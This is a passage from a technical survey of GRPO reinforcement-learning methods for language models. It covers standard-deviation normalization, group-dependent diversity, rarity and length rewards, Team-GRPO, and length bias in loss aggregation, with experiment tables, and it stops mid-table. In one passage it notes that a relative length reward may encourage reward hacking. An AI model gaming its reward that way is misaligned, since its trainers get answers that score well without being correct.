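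Some trainers subtract the KL penalty from the reward before computing advantages. Under mean subtraction alone, this amounts to maximizing the average of reward minus penalty. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, prove that this is no longer true once the trainer also divides by the standard deviation. The penalty then changes both the mean and the spread of the group's rewards, and the division rescales the penalty along with the rewards. They therefore add the penalty after computing the advantages, so that only the verifier's scores determine how responses in a group compare.

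### Graded rewards and groups of two

Graded rewards, such as a reward model's scores, can show whether responses differ greatly or hardly at all, which right-or-wrong rewards cannot. Dividing by the standard deviation discards this information. Vojnovic and Yun observe that GRPO's advantages stay the same if one adds a constant to every reward in a group or multiplies every reward by the same positive number, because subtracting the mean cancels the constant and the division cancels the multiplier. For example, rewards of 1, 2 and 3 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. The division also cancels a small coefficient on a shaping term when the rewards in a group differ only in that term.

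In the extreme case of a group of two, the response with the higher reward always gets an advantage of 1 and the other gets −1, or both get 0 if they tie. The advantages depend only on the order of the rewards, so rewards of 10 and 11 produce the same advantages as rewards of 10 and 10.01.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can change which behaviour training reinforces. Suppose a model can answer a prompt in a cautious way that always scores 5, or in a risky way that scores 6 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. The cautious way has the higher average reward, 5 against 3.6. In a group with one response of each kind, the higher-scoring response gets an advantage of 1 and the other gets −1. The risky response scores higher 60% of the time, so its average advantage is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and training makes risky answers more likely. If the trainer only subtracts the mean, the risky response's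 average advantage is half the difference in average reward, or −0.7, and training makes cautious answers more likely.

Vojnovic and Yun show that in groups of two, the reward part of GRPO's objective is, up to constants, the probability that a response beats one from the current model. This matches Nash Learning from Human Feedback, which trains directly on pairwise preferences. In GRPO, a scorer judges each response separately, and the advantage formula creates the comparison. In very large groups, the objective for each prompt is again the average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. The cautious answer then has the higher advantage, and the division only affects how much weight the prompt gets.

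The loss of scale also matters when a KL penalty is supposed to limit how far the model moves from the reference copy according to the size of the reward differences. Suppose a question has two possible answers with rewards of 0.51 and 0.49, the reference copy gives them equal probability, and β is 0.04. Under Vojnovic and Yun's formulas, training settles with the better answer at a probability of 98% in groups of two and 99.96% in very large groups. The result would be the same if the rewards were 1 and 0. With the same penalty but no division, the better answer settles at about 62% in very large groups, because a reward gap of 0.02 is small beside the penalty. If that gap is an error in the reward model, GRPO with division would turn it into a near-certain preference.

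### The case for division as a step size

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) defends the division with an optimization argument based on curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. A long step can overshoot where the objective curves sharply, but is safe where it is nearly flat. When a prompt's success rate is near 0 or 1, small changes in the parameters barely affect that rate, so the objective is nearly flat. Dividing by the standard deviation lengthens the step on these prompts. On this view, the division adapts the step size to each prompt, an effect that Liu and colleagues call a bias.

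Ge and colleagues prove their results for a simplified model. It gives each complete response a fixed list of features and makes its probability proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of them. Training picks one prompt at random per step and uses its exact gradient and exact standard deviation, so there is no sampling noise. They add three assumptions:

1. Each prompt has exactly one correct response.
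2. The standard deviation of the reward on prompt i at step t is at most a known number Cᵢₜ, which is no larger than one half.
3. The features of different prompts are orthogonal, so an update on one prompt leaves the success rates of the others unchanged.

Let X be the largest norm of any prompt's feature matrix. The curvature of a prompt's success rate p is then at most 4X² · p(1 − p). Dividing the step by the variance p(1 − p), as this bound alone would suggest, could carry the model to a region where p is closer to one half and the curvature is greater. Ge and colleagues show that the curvature stays below 2.5X² · √(p(1 − p)) within a distance of √(p(1 − p))/X from the current parameters. A GRPO step of suitable size stays within that distance, which is why the square root appears.

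Their main theorem bounds the size of the gradient on each prompt. With n prompts and a starting success rate of p₀, the smallest expected squared gradient over T steps of plain REINFORCE is at most

2n(1 − p₀)X² / T

For GRPO, the bound is the same expression multiplied by 2.5 times the average of Cᵢₜ over the T steps. GRPO's bound, averaged over prompts, is better if the average standard deviation is below 0.4, the value at a success rate of 0.2 or 0.8. This condition is easy to meet because the standard deviation never exceeds 0.5 and shrinks as the model learns to solve more prompts reliably.

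The theorem is a limited defence because it compares two upper bounds, and the method with the lower bound is not necessarily faster. A small gradient is also an ambiguous sign of success, because it occurs both on prompts the model has solved and on prompts it almost never answers correctly.

More importantly, the third assumption rules out the situation in which difficulty bias would do harm. If no prompt's update affects any other prompt, giving extra weight to very easy and very hard prompts doesn't hurt the prompts in between. The criticism of bias concerns prompts that compete for the same parameters, as in the example where one prompt gained a point and another lost two. Ge and colleagues measured the angles between different prompts' gradients while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The gradients were nearly orthogonal at the start but became increasingly coupled, so the assumption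 fits early training best.

They also propose a variant, IS-GRPO (importance-sampling GRPO), whose guarantee does not need the third assumption. It samples each prompt with a probability proportional to its standard deviation, then divides by that standard deviation as usual. A prompt with a standard deviation of 0.3 is sampled 0.6 times as often as one at 0.5, but its updates are multiplied by a factor 1/0.6 times as large. These two effects cancel, so the expected update points along the gradient of the plain average success rate. IS-GRPO thus keeps the adapted step size without the arcsine objective.

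### Training results at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters

Ge and colleagues tested the theory on language models, using groups of eight. They compared GRPO's division with mean subtraction alone and with batch-wide normalization, which divides by a standard deviation computed over all prompts in the batch. In the smaller experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for 500 steps on an easy and a hard part of GSM8K, with three runs per method:

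| Final accuracy (%) | GSM8K, easy part | GSM8K, hard part | MATH, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO's division | 97.2 ± 0.4 | 87.1 ± 1.2 | 58.3 ± 0.9 |
| Batch-wide normalization | 96.1 ± 0.5 | 85.3 ± 1.3 | 55.7 ± 1.1 |
| Mean subtraction alone | 95.1 ± 0.6 | 84.2 ± 1.5 | 54.1 ± 1.3 |

GRPO's division by the standard deviation did best in every column, beating mean subtraction alone by 2.1 to 4.2 points. The comparison does not appear to favour division unfairly, because Ge and colleagues tried five learning rates for each method and reported all three methods at the rate that worked best for mean subtraction.

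The timing of the gain partly fits their explanation. For the first 100 steps, the methods performed alike because most prompts with a learning signal had similar success rates. Between steps 100 and 300, success rates spread out, and the lead over mean subtraction grew to about 3 points on the easy part and 7 on the hard part before narrowing. The theorem's condition held throughout, including the first 100 steps, so meeting it is not enough to predict a gain.

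Ge and colleagues also tested the link between reward variance and curvature, using the diagonal of the Fisher information, a standard substitute for curvature that takes less computation. Reward variance and this substitute had a correlation of 0.41 when measured at the same point in training and no significant correlation when measured at different points. This supports the idea that the standard deviation carries some information about the right step size, although the correlation is modest.

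The results at 7 billion parameters depend on the training set. When Ge and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the harder levels of MATH and tested it on AMC, an American mathematics competition, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation scored about 6 points higher than mean subtraction alone and about 2 points higher than batch-wide normalization after 400 steps. They ran each method only once, and scores on such a small test are noisy.

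The better-replicated experiment used 256 MATH problems of all levels, 68% of which the model could already solve. Over three runs per method, accuracy on these training problems late in training averaged 85.9% with GRPO's division by the standard deviation, 86.1% with mean subtraction alone and 85.4% with batch-wide normalization. Each figure varied by 0.6 points between runs, so the three methods were indistinguishable.

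Ge and colleagues give three reasons for the lack of a difference:

- In a mixed group of eight, 1/σ lies between 2.0 and 3.0, so the division can change the relative weight of two groups by a factor of at most 1.5.
- The AdamW optimizer largely cancels any rescaling that all prompts share.
- The model had already solved most prompts, and the few that still gave a learning signal had similar success rates.

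The first two reasons apply equally to the smaller model, where the division did help, so Ge and colleagues attribute the difference to the third, the lack of variety among the remaining prompts. This explanation is plausible but untested, since the two experiments also differed in model size, training data and evaluation.

IS-GRPO reached 87.1% in the same experiment, one point above mean subtraction. It estimated each prompt's standard deviation from past groups and rarely sampled prompts that the model nearly always solved or nearly always failed. Ge and colleagues attribute its lead to this selection, because dividing by σ cannot produce a signal when every response in a group gets the same reward. When the model already solves most of the training set, the choice of prompts appears to matter more than how the trainer scales their advantages.

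## Theory and experiments on rewards defined by comparison within the group

The analyses so far assume that a response would get the same reward in any group. Many newer rewards depend on the other responses in the group, for example by including a bonus for an answer that none of them gives. With such a reward, subtracting the group mean changes the training objective, even without dividing by the standard deviation. In groups of two, the subtraction can cancel a diversity bonus entirely.

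### Four rewards that depend on the group

Diversity bonuses counter the tendency of reinforcement learning to make a model repeat its best answer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, proposed DARLING (Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning), which multiplies a response's quality score qᵢ by its average distance from its groupmates:

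rᵢ = qᵢ · (1/(G − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} d(yᵢ, yⱼ)

A trained classifier sets the distance d between two responses to 0 if they mean the same thing and to 1 if they don't. In a group of four jokes where only two use the same pun, those two each have an average distance of 2/3 from the rest of the group, and the other two have an average of 1. *Creative Priming* (2026) still uses this method and a similar one based on cosine distance as baselines.

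A rarity bonus looks only at how often an answer occurs. Anschel, Shoshan and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked a model to pick one item from a list of L valid options. If fᵢ is the share of the group's valid answers that match answer i, a valid answer earns

rᵢ = 1 − (fᵢ − 1/L)

and an invalid one earns −1.

Win rates come from a judge that compares responses in pairs. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, used them to train image generators, mainly as a remedy for scores that differ too little within a group. The reward is the share of groupmates that a response beats:

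rᵢ = (number of groupmates that response i beats) / (G − 1)

Length rewards can also be relative. *Kimi k1.5* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model whose answers grew much longer during training, gives a correct answer of length |yᵢ| a length reward of

0.5 − (|yᵢ| − shortest length in the group) / (longest length − shortest length)

A correct answer gets a length reward of 0.5 if it is the shortest in its group and −0.5 if it is the longest. A wrong answer gets the same score as a correct answer of its length if that score is negative, and 0 otherwise, so a short wrong answer earns no bonus. If all answers are equally long, they all get 0. Training starts without the length reward because the penalty could slow early training. After this phase, the trainer multiplies the length reward by a weight and adds it to the reward for correctness. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive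 Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) warns that the rule still favours short wrong answers over long wrong ones, which may encourage reward hacking.

Under linear scaling, three correct answers of 1,000, 1,200 and 1,400 tokens get length rewards of 0.5, 0 and −0.5. If the group also contains a fourth correct answer of 9,000 tokens, the first three get 0.5, 0.475 and 0.45. The reward for the 1,400-token answer rises by 0.95, although the answer itself hasn't changed. *ERR+* (2026) criticizes linear scaling because one answer at the token limit nearly erases the differences among the rest.

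### A response's effect on its groupmates' rewards

These rewards violate the independence condition that makes mean subtraction harmless. A duplicate, for example, lowers the diversity bonus of the answer it duplicates.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, calculate what training then aims at. Their result covers any reward that treats the groupmates symmetrically, and it concerns mean subtraction alone. They define two quantities for a response y:

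- own(y) is the average reward that y earns for itself, taken over random groupmates.
- ext(y), the externality, is the average total reward of its G − 1 groupmates when y is in the group.

Suppose the aim is to maximize the group objective, which is the expected mean reward of a group. Any response can affect any reward in the group, so the policy-gradient calculation multiplies each response's direction s(y) = ∇ log π(y | x) by the total reward of the group. For a given y, that total averages own(y) + ext(y). The gradient of the group objective is therefore the average over responses of

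(own(y) + ext(y)) · s(y)

Under RLOO, the response's reward averages own(y) and the baseline averages ext(y)/(G − 1), so the expected update is instead the average of

(own(y) − ext(y)/(G − 1)) · s(y)

Subtracting the full group mean only rescales this result. A response's effect on its groupmates therefore has weight +1 in the group objective but −1/(G − 1) under mean subtraction. For an ordinary reward, ext(y) is the same for every response and averages out, which recovers the earlier proof.

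The negative weight explains the word "tournament" in the title. Lowering the mean reward of a response's groupmates increases its advantage as much as raising its own reward by the same amount, and the advantages in a group always sum to zero. REINFORCE without a group baseline gives the effect on groupmates a weight of 0. With mean subtraction, the weight moves closer to 0 as the group gets larger, but it never reaches +1.

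Anschel and colleagues argued that a reward computed from the group keeps the estimate unbiased as long as its formula does not contain the model's parameters. That condition is enough if every response receives credit for the whole group's reward. But their method credits each response only with its own reward, which leaves out the externality, meaning the response's effect on the other responses' rewards. Subtracting the group mean then reintroduces that effect with the wrong sign.

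When the whole group shares a single score, every advantage is zero. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) had this problem in *Sample What You Say*, where they scored how well a group's answers matched a target distribution. To get around it, they split 256 responses into four subgroups and compared the subgroups' scores, but training did not reduce the error. *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (2026) avoids the problem by giving each response credit for its average distance from the others.

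### Diversity bonuses in groups of two and more

Take two answers of quality 0.8 and a reward of q(1 + λD), where D is the average distance from the groupmates and λ = 2. If the answers differ completely, each earns 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. If they coincide, each earns 0.8. Both advantages are zero in either case, because the two rewards are equal. When the qualities differ, the first response's advantage is

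½ (q₁ − q₂)(1 + λD)

With qualities of 0.9 and 0.7, the better answer gets an advantage of 0.1 if the two answers match and 0.3 if they differ. The diversity bonus therefore triples the push toward the better answer when the pair is already diverse. Dividing by the standard deviation does not help, because in a group of two it keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards.

In larger groups, part of the bonus survives. Suppose the reward is f(y) + λD, so that quality and diversity simply add up, and let Φ(y) be the average distance between y and a random response. The response's own bonus averages λΦ(y). It also makes up a fraction 1/(G − 1) of each groupmate's bonus, which adds another λΦ(y) across the G − 1 groupmates. The group objective therefore counts the bonus twice, while mean subtraction counts it 1 − 1/(G − 1) times. The surviving share is

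(G − 2) / (2(G − 1))

| Group size | Share of the bonus that survives | Factor on λ that restores it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | none |
| 4 | 1/3 | 3 |
| 8 | 3/7 | 7/3 |
| 32 | 15/31 | 31/15 |
| Very large | 1/2 | 2 |

Multiplying the coefficient λ by the factor in the last column restores the objective exactly, but only if the bonus is additive and the distance is symmetric. If quality multiplies distance, as in DARLING, the pair's rewards also contain a term that is added for the better response and subtracted for the worse one. This term cancels when the group's rewards are summed, but subtracting the mean does not remove it, and a larger λ magnifies it along with the rest of the reward. In exact calculations with graded quality and continuous distances, Gao and colleagues found that the best coefficient recovered on average 11% of the optimal objective at G = 2, 89% at G = 4 and 96% at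 G = 8.

*Rewarding the Rare* (2026) multiplies each response's advantage by a rarity weight, 1/f^α, where f is the number of responses in the group that use the same strategy and α lies between 0 and 1. Because the weight is applied after the group mean is subtracted, the subtraction can't cancel it. But if all responses in a group earn the same reward, their advantages are zero and remain zero after weighting, whether their strategies are rare or common.

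### Team-GRPO

Gao and colleagues' correction credits each response with what it adds to the group. Let R(S) be the total reward of a set S of responses, computed as if S were the whole group. The Team-GRPO advantage of response k is

Aₖ = R(whole group) − (G/(G − 1)) · R(group without response k)

The first term multiplies the response's direction by the group's total reward, as the gradient of the group objective requires. The second term does not depend on response k, so it is a valid baseline. For ordinary rewards, the formula reduces to RLOO.

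Suppose three of four equally good responses are identical, and each response's reward is the share of the other responses that differ from it. The different response gets 1 and the duplicates get 1/3 each, for a total of 2. Without the different response, the other three would get nothing, so its advantage is 2 − (4/3) · 0 = 2. Without one of the duplicates, the remaining three would get 1/2, 1/2 and 1, so a duplicate's advantage is 2 − (4/3) · 2 = −0.67. RLOO would give the different response an advantage of 0.67 and each duplicate −0.22. The first two advantages are 3 times the RLOO values, which matches the factor for groups of four in the table.

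For rewards built from pairwise distances, the trainer can remove a response by deleting one row and one column from a matrix it has already computed. A judge that scores the whole set at once would need G extra calls per group. In a group of two, removing one response leaves nothing to measure distance against, so Team-GRPO subtracts a prediction based on the other response and the rest of the batch. At matched scale, the variance of the estimate was 1.1 to 2.1 times that of RLOO in groups of four or more, and 5.3 times in groups of three.

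### Tests on a 9-billion-parameter model

Gao and colleagues first trained Qwen3.5-9B on prompts with four options worth 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, plus a bonus equal to the share of groupmates that chose a different option. The model answered with a single letter, so they could read its probabilities directly. After 500 steps it chose the options with these frequencies:

| Method | Worth 1 | Worth 0.5 | Worth 0.2 | Worth 0 |
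|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean subtraction, G = 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean subtraction, G = 4 | 87.8% | 12.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean subtraction, G = 8 | 79.7% | 20.3% | 0% | 0% |
| No group baseline, G = 2 | 75.8% | 24.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Team-GRPO, G = 2 | 54.1% | 28.5% | 13.6% | 3.8% |

In each of the 12 runs for which the theory gives a formula, the absolute differences between predicted and measured probabilities added up to at most 0.018. In groups of two, mean subtraction put all the probability on the best option even when the bonus was five times as large. In groups of four, tripling the bonus moved the mean-subtraction result to the Team-GRPO solution.

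The second test used GlobalOpinionQA, which pairs survey questions with the answers that people in different countries gave. The model had to answer as a randomly chosen adult from a given country, so that its answers would reproduce that country's distribution. The reward for answer y was 2t(y) minus the share of the other responses in the group that gave the same answer, where t(y) is the share of people in that country who gave answer y. In a group of two, the subtracted term is the same for both responses and cancels, so the advantage is t(y₁) − t(y₂) and training favours the more popular answer.

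Arabi and colleagues had already studied a version of this reward that counts matching groupmates twice. They proved that it gives the correct gradient before mean subtraction, and that subtracting the mean adds a term of weight 1/G that pushes the model toward fewer answers. If the model can represent any distribution, this term shifts the resulting distribution by at most 1/(G − 2) in total variation distance, or 0.016 in groups of 64.

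Gao and colleagues trained for 200 steps with 256 responses per step and tested on 510 unseen questions. The table shows the squared error, which was 0.197 before training:

| Method | G = 2 | G = 4 | G = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean subtraction | 0.491 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| Mean subtraction and standard-deviation division | 0.508 | 0.207 | – |
| Arabi and colleagues' reward with mean subtraction | 0.491 | 0.096 | 0.073 |
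| Team-GRPO | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.077 |

In groups of two, mean subtraction made the model much worse than before training. On 97% of the test items, the trained model gave the same answer at least 90% of the time. REINFORCE without a group baseline reached 0.131, so the usual baseline was worse than none here. In groups of eight, counting matches twice worked about as well as Team-GRPO, as the 1/G result implies.

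In the third test, on open-ended requests, Gao and colleagues trained on 4,000 chat prompts with the reward q(1 + 2D). They did three runs per setting, each lasting 150 steps with 64 responses per step. They then sampled ten answers to each of 400 prompts from NoveltyBench, a benchmark that counts distinct answers and computes a "utility" score for the quality of the novel ones.

| Method | Utility | Distinct answers out of 10 | Quality of first answer |
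|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.01 | 4.33 | 7.58 |
| Mean subtraction, G = 2 | 3.44 | 2.65 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO, G = 2 | 4.61 | 4.56 | 8.51 |
| Mean subtraction, G = 8 | 4.12 | 3.51 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, G = 8 | 4.68 | 4.55 | 8.70 |

When asked for a random prime number below 50, the model trained with mean subtraction in groups of two gave 23 in seven of ten answers, while the Team-GRPO model named six different primes. Under mean subtraction, raising λ from 0.25 to 2 reduced the average distance between training responses from 0.193 to 0.147, as the formula for two answers suggests. A language model from another family judged responses to 100 of the prompts and also preferred Team-GRPO on both set measures. Team-GRPO's first answers are somewhat lower in quality, so mean subtraction remains the better choice for a developer who will only show users one response.

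### How much diversity survives in larger groups

Earlier papers reported good results with mean subtraction, which seems to conflict with these findings. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in groups of eight. With a quality reward alone, GRPO reduced the number of distinct NoveltyBench answers from 5.28 to 2.08. With DARLING, which does not divide by the standard deviation, the number was 5.49. DARLING also had a higher win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, at 55.2% compared with 48.7% for GRPO. With a 4-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, DARLING beat GRPO by 3.5 points in accuracy and by 7.6 points in the chance of at least one correct answer in 128 attempts.

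Group size explains part of the difference. In exact calculations by Gao and colleagues, mean subtraction reaches 83% of Team-GRPO's objective on a DARLING-type reward at G = 2 and 96% at G = 8. DARLING's reward is also harsher than q(1 + 2D), since it gives zero to an answer equivalent to all the others in its group, regardless of quality. But larger groups do not always help. When the reward is correctness times the number of different strategies in the group, mean subtraction reaches 67% of Team-GRPO's objective at G = 2 but only 44% at G = 8, where it converges to one correct strategy.

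Anschel and colleagues' rarity bonus works for another reason. All valid items on their lists are equally good, so the bonus doesn't have to outweigh differences in quality, and an even spread remains optimal when the bonus's weight is halved. Their trained models picked almost uniformly from lists. When asked 500 times for an item in an open category such as cities, a 32-billion-parameter model gave 147 different answers on average, up from 24. Arabi and colleagues object that the frequency fᵢ includes the response itself. With a uniform target, including it adds the same 1/G to every valid answer's frequency, which only rescales the bonus.

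Li and colleagues' results also help separate the possible causes of lost diversity. Removing the standard-deviation division from GRPO with a quality reward raised the number of distinct answers only from 2.08 to 2.28. Since mean subtraction is harmless for such a reward, most of the fall from 5.28 probably came from optimizing quality alone. The division reduced diversity more when a diversity term was present, with DARLING producing 3.35 distinct answers with the division and 5.49 without it.

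### When the group total is the wrong objective

Gao and colleagues address the objection that a designer may not want to maximize the group's total reward. They reply that a designer might want to credit a response either for its total effect on the group or for its own reward with the groupmates held fixed, but never for lowering the groupmates' rewards. Mean subtraction achieves neither aim. For the second, they offer another unbiased estimator, which recomputes the groupmates' rewards as if the response were absent and subtracts their mean. They also note that the results reported for the methods they examine mostly measure properties of a set of answers, such as coverage, which suggests that the methods' designers care about the group.

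The reply is convincing for diversity bonuses in small groups. In a group of two, the bonus has a positive weight under both aims but no weight under mean subtraction. In a group of 64, each groupmate's reward has a weight of only −1/63, so mean subtraction comes close to crediting each response for its own reward.

Win rates are different, because one response's win is another's loss. Without ties, the average win rate in a group is always one half, however good the responses are. Team-GRPO would therefore give every response an advantage of zero, whereas mean subtraction still gives a positive advantage to responses that win more than half their comparisons. Gao and colleagues accept that the tournament is harmless when win rates are the only reward. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), which ranks long-form answers within each group, uses separate evaluations to measure progress because its rewards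 measure only relative standing.

The length reward from *Kimi k1.5* is a harder case for their reply. If a group has correct answers of 1,000, 1,200, 1,400 and 1,600 tokens, the four length rewards sum to 0. If the longest answer has 9,000 tokens instead, they sum to 0.925, so the extremely long answer raises the group total. Its own length reward is −0.5 in both cases. After mean subtraction, it gets −0.50 at 1,600 tokens and −0.73 at 9,000, because the longer answer raises the other three rewards and therefore the mean subtracted from its own. A designer who wants shorter answers would want this negative weight on the other answers' rewards.

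## Training experiments on response length

Reasoning models often write longer answers as reinforcement learning proceeds, and part of that growth can come from the loss formula. GRPO's original loss divides each response's advantage by its length, which weakens the penalty on long wrong answers. In several experiments with this loss, wrong answers lengthened more than correct ones, but the effect ranged from slight to severe depending on the model. Longer answers can also reflect useful reasoning, up to a point.

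### Dividing by a response's own length

All tokens in a response share one advantage. Loss aggregation, the rule for averaging the training loss over tokens and responses, determines how much each token counts. GRPO first averages the loss over the tokens in each response, then averages the results over the responses.

In a group split evenly between correct and wrong answers, each correct answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer has −1. This advantage is divided by the response's length. Leaving out the factor 1/G that all responses share, each token of a 100-token wrong answer gets −0.01, while each token of a 1,000-token wrong answer gets −0.001. Correct answers of the same lengths get +0.01 and +0.001 per token. Training therefore favours shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones, an effect Liu and colleagues call the response-level length bias.

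When rewards are right-or-wrong and a group contains both correct and wrong answers, the correct ones always have a positive advantage and the wrong ones a negative advantage. The rest of the group therefore changes only the size of a response's learning signal per token. In a group of eight, a 1,000-token wrong answer gets −0.0004 per token if only one other answer is correct and −0.0026 if all the others are.

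With graded rewards, the other responses in the group can also change the sign of a response's advantage. Suppose a reward model gives a 1,000-token essay and a 100-token essay in the same group a score of 6. If the group's mean is 5, both essays have positive advantages, and the short one gets ten times as much reinforcement per token. If the mean is 7, both have negative advantages, and the short one gets ten times the penalty per token. Training therefore favours shorter responses when the score is above the group's mean and longer ones when it is below. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) proposes a form of length control for open-ended tasks that changes the size of each advantage but not its sign.

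The division also breaks the proof that the groupmates' rewards cancel on average. With RLOO's baseline bᵢ, response i now contributes (rᵢ − bᵢ)sᵢ/|yᵢ|, and the baseline term no longer averages to zero because the response's own length multiplies it. Writing E for the average over the model's responses to a prompt, the expected update is

∇E[r/|y|] − p · ∇E[1/|y|]

The first term favours short correct answers. The second comes entirely from the mean reward of the other responses in the group, and it favours long answers whether or not they are correct.

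### The Dr. GRPO experiments

In March 2025, Liu and colleagues argued that the length bias might explain part of the steady growth in the length of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers during training. Many researchers had taken this growth as a sign that the model was learning skills such as checking its own work. Other teams had seen similar growth with PPO. PPO's formula does not divide by response length, but Liu and colleagues found this division in the PPO loss of all five open-source codebases they inspected. They suspect that it came from pretraining code, which packs text into blocks of fixed length, so dividing by length is dividing by a constant.

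Dr. GRPO removes the division by the standard deviation, which affects how much prompts of different difficulty count. It also divides each response's loss by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens the model may generate, instead of by the response's length. Every token of a wrong answer then gets the same penalty, however long the answer is.

Liu and colleagues compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH questions with right-or-wrong rewards. Answers grew longer under both methods while the reward was rising. Once the reward levelled off, they kept growing under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. On five mathematics benchmarks, Dr. GRPO reached about the same accuracy as GRPO with fewer tokens, and its wrong answers were substantially shorter.

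A second comparison used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Under GRPO, its accuracy and answer length rose together, which could suggest that it had learned to reason at length. Under Dr. GRPO, answer length grew much less as accuracy rose.

Every Dr. GRPO run included both deletions, so these comparisons cannot show which one kept answers short. Removing the length divisor is the more likely cause. Bay and Yearick's identity implies that, with right-or-wrong rewards, dividing by the standard deviation scales a group's whole update, so it cannot favour long answers over short ones within the group. It could still affect length by giving more weight to hard prompts on which answers tend to be long.

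Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, made the deletions one at a time, training a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on GSM8K for 80 steps with two runs per variant. One variant only replaced the length divisor with a constant, and another also dropped the standard-deviation division, which gives Dr. GRPO. Average accuracy ranged from 49.7% to 53.7% across all variants, including two with other changes. Dr. GRPO did best, with 52.9% and 54.4% in its two runs compared with 52.6% for standard GRPO, but this lead is no larger than the variation between runs.

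Hou doesn't report answer lengths for the separate variants, so his experiment separates their effects on accuracy but not on length. The model's answers were also short, growing from about 107 tokens to between 126 and 136 in a standard run of 200 steps, so a length bias could have had little effect.

### Token-level averaging in DAPO

*DAPO* (2025) keeps the standard-deviation division but aggregates the loss differently, adding up the terms for all tokens in the group and dividing by the total number of tokens. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training techniques, explains that DAPO does this because each token of a long response has little influence under GRPO's rule, which makes it harder for the model to learn from long, complex answers.

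Apart from the shared factor 1/G, DAPO's rule amounts to dividing each token's advantage by the mean length of the group's responses. Consider an evenly split group of eight with four correct answers of 400 tokens, two wrong answers of 100 tokens and two of 1,000. The mean length is 475. With an advantage of −1 for each wrong answer, the three rules give these penalties:

| Divisor | Penalty per token, 100-token wrong answer | Penalty per token, 1,000-token wrong answer |
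|---|---|---|
| The response's own length (GRPO) | −0.0100 | −0.0010 |
| The group's mean length (DAPO) | −0.0021 | −0.0021 |
| A constant, here 3,000 (as in Dr. GRPO) | −0.0003 | −0.0003 |

DAPO's divisor, unlike the constant, depends on the lengths of the other responses in the group. In a group of eight 500-token responses, lengthening one to 9,000 tokens raises the mean length from 500 to about 1,560, so every token in the other seven counts 68% less. The two divisors also differ in scale, but that matters little because a trainer can adjust the learning rate.

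All tokens in the group still share one divisor, so the responses have the same weights relative to each other as they would with a constant divisor. A long response increases the divisor, which reduces the weight of its prompt relative to other prompts. Some trainers instead average over all tokens in the batch, as *ARLArena* (2026) describes. One very long response then shrinks the update from every prompt by the same factor, much like a smaller step size.

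Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff*, calculate when token-level averaging makes answers longer. A response ends when the model picks a special end token. Reinforcing any other token makes stopping less likely at that point, and reinforcing the end token makes it more likely. Because the group's advantages sum to zero, adding up these effects over all tokens gives a net push toward length proportional to

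σ · (mean length of correct answers − mean length of wrong answers)

Training therefore lengthens answers only when the correct ones are longer. Han and colleagues conclude that GRPO amplifies any existing relationship between length and correctness in the model's answers, and that the model cannot gain from length alone.

Their calculation assumes token-level averaging, and the conclusion does not carry over to GRPO's original loss. There, the same count gives a push proportional to

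σ · (average of 1/length among wrong answers − average of 1/length among correct answers)

In the example group, wrong answers average 550 tokens and correct ones 400, so token-level averaging pushes toward shorter answers. GRPO's original loss pushes toward longer ones because it depends on the average of 1/length, which is 0.0055 for wrong answers and 0.0025 for correct ones. The average is higher for wrong answers because two of them are only 100 tokens long, and the loss penalizes each of their tokens heavily. This calculation treats every position as an equally likely place to stop, so it is better evidence of the push's direction than of its strength.

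*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, attributes the length bias to token-level averaging and recommends averaging within each response first, but Liu and colleagues attribute the bias to averaging within each response. The guide's advice might help when correct answers are longer than wrong ones, because it reduces the influence of the longer answers. When wrong answers are longer, it would weaken the penalty on them.

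### Balanced Aggregation

Token-level averaging also gives wrong answers more weight than correct ones when the wrong answers are longer on average. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that this rule weights the correct side of a group's update by the mean length of the correct answers and the wrong side by the mean length of the wrong ones. If wrong answers average 1,000 tokens and correct ones 500, the wrong side counts twice as much. GRPO's original rule gives the two sides equal weight, but it reduces the influence of each token in a long answer.

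Huang and colleagues compromise by averaging over tokens separately for correct and wrong answers, then weighting the two averages by the number of answers of each kind. In the example group above, this divides the advantage of each token by 400 in correct answers and by 550 in wrong ones. The total contributions of correct and wrong answers then balance, and a 1,000-token wrong answer gets the same penalty per token as a 100-token one. For graded rewards, they use sums of advantages instead of numbers of answers.

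The Balanced Aggregation paper describes the unequal weighting of responses under token-level averaging as a bias. The exact gradient of the expected reward also gives longer responses more weight, because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens and a longer response contributes more terms. Liu and colleagues use "bias" to mean a departure from that gradient, and by that definition Balanced Aggregation is itself biased. The argument for it therefore has to rest on how well it works in training.

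Huang and colleagues tested the three rules on two models and two sets of mathematics problems, DAPO-17k and Polaris. They used groups of 16, trained for 500 steps and kept the standard-deviation division throughout. The table gives the highest average accuracy during training on six mathematics and programming benchmarks, followed by the accuracy at the last step:

| Model and training set | GRPO's rule | Token-level averaging | Balanced Aggregation |
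|---|---|---|---|
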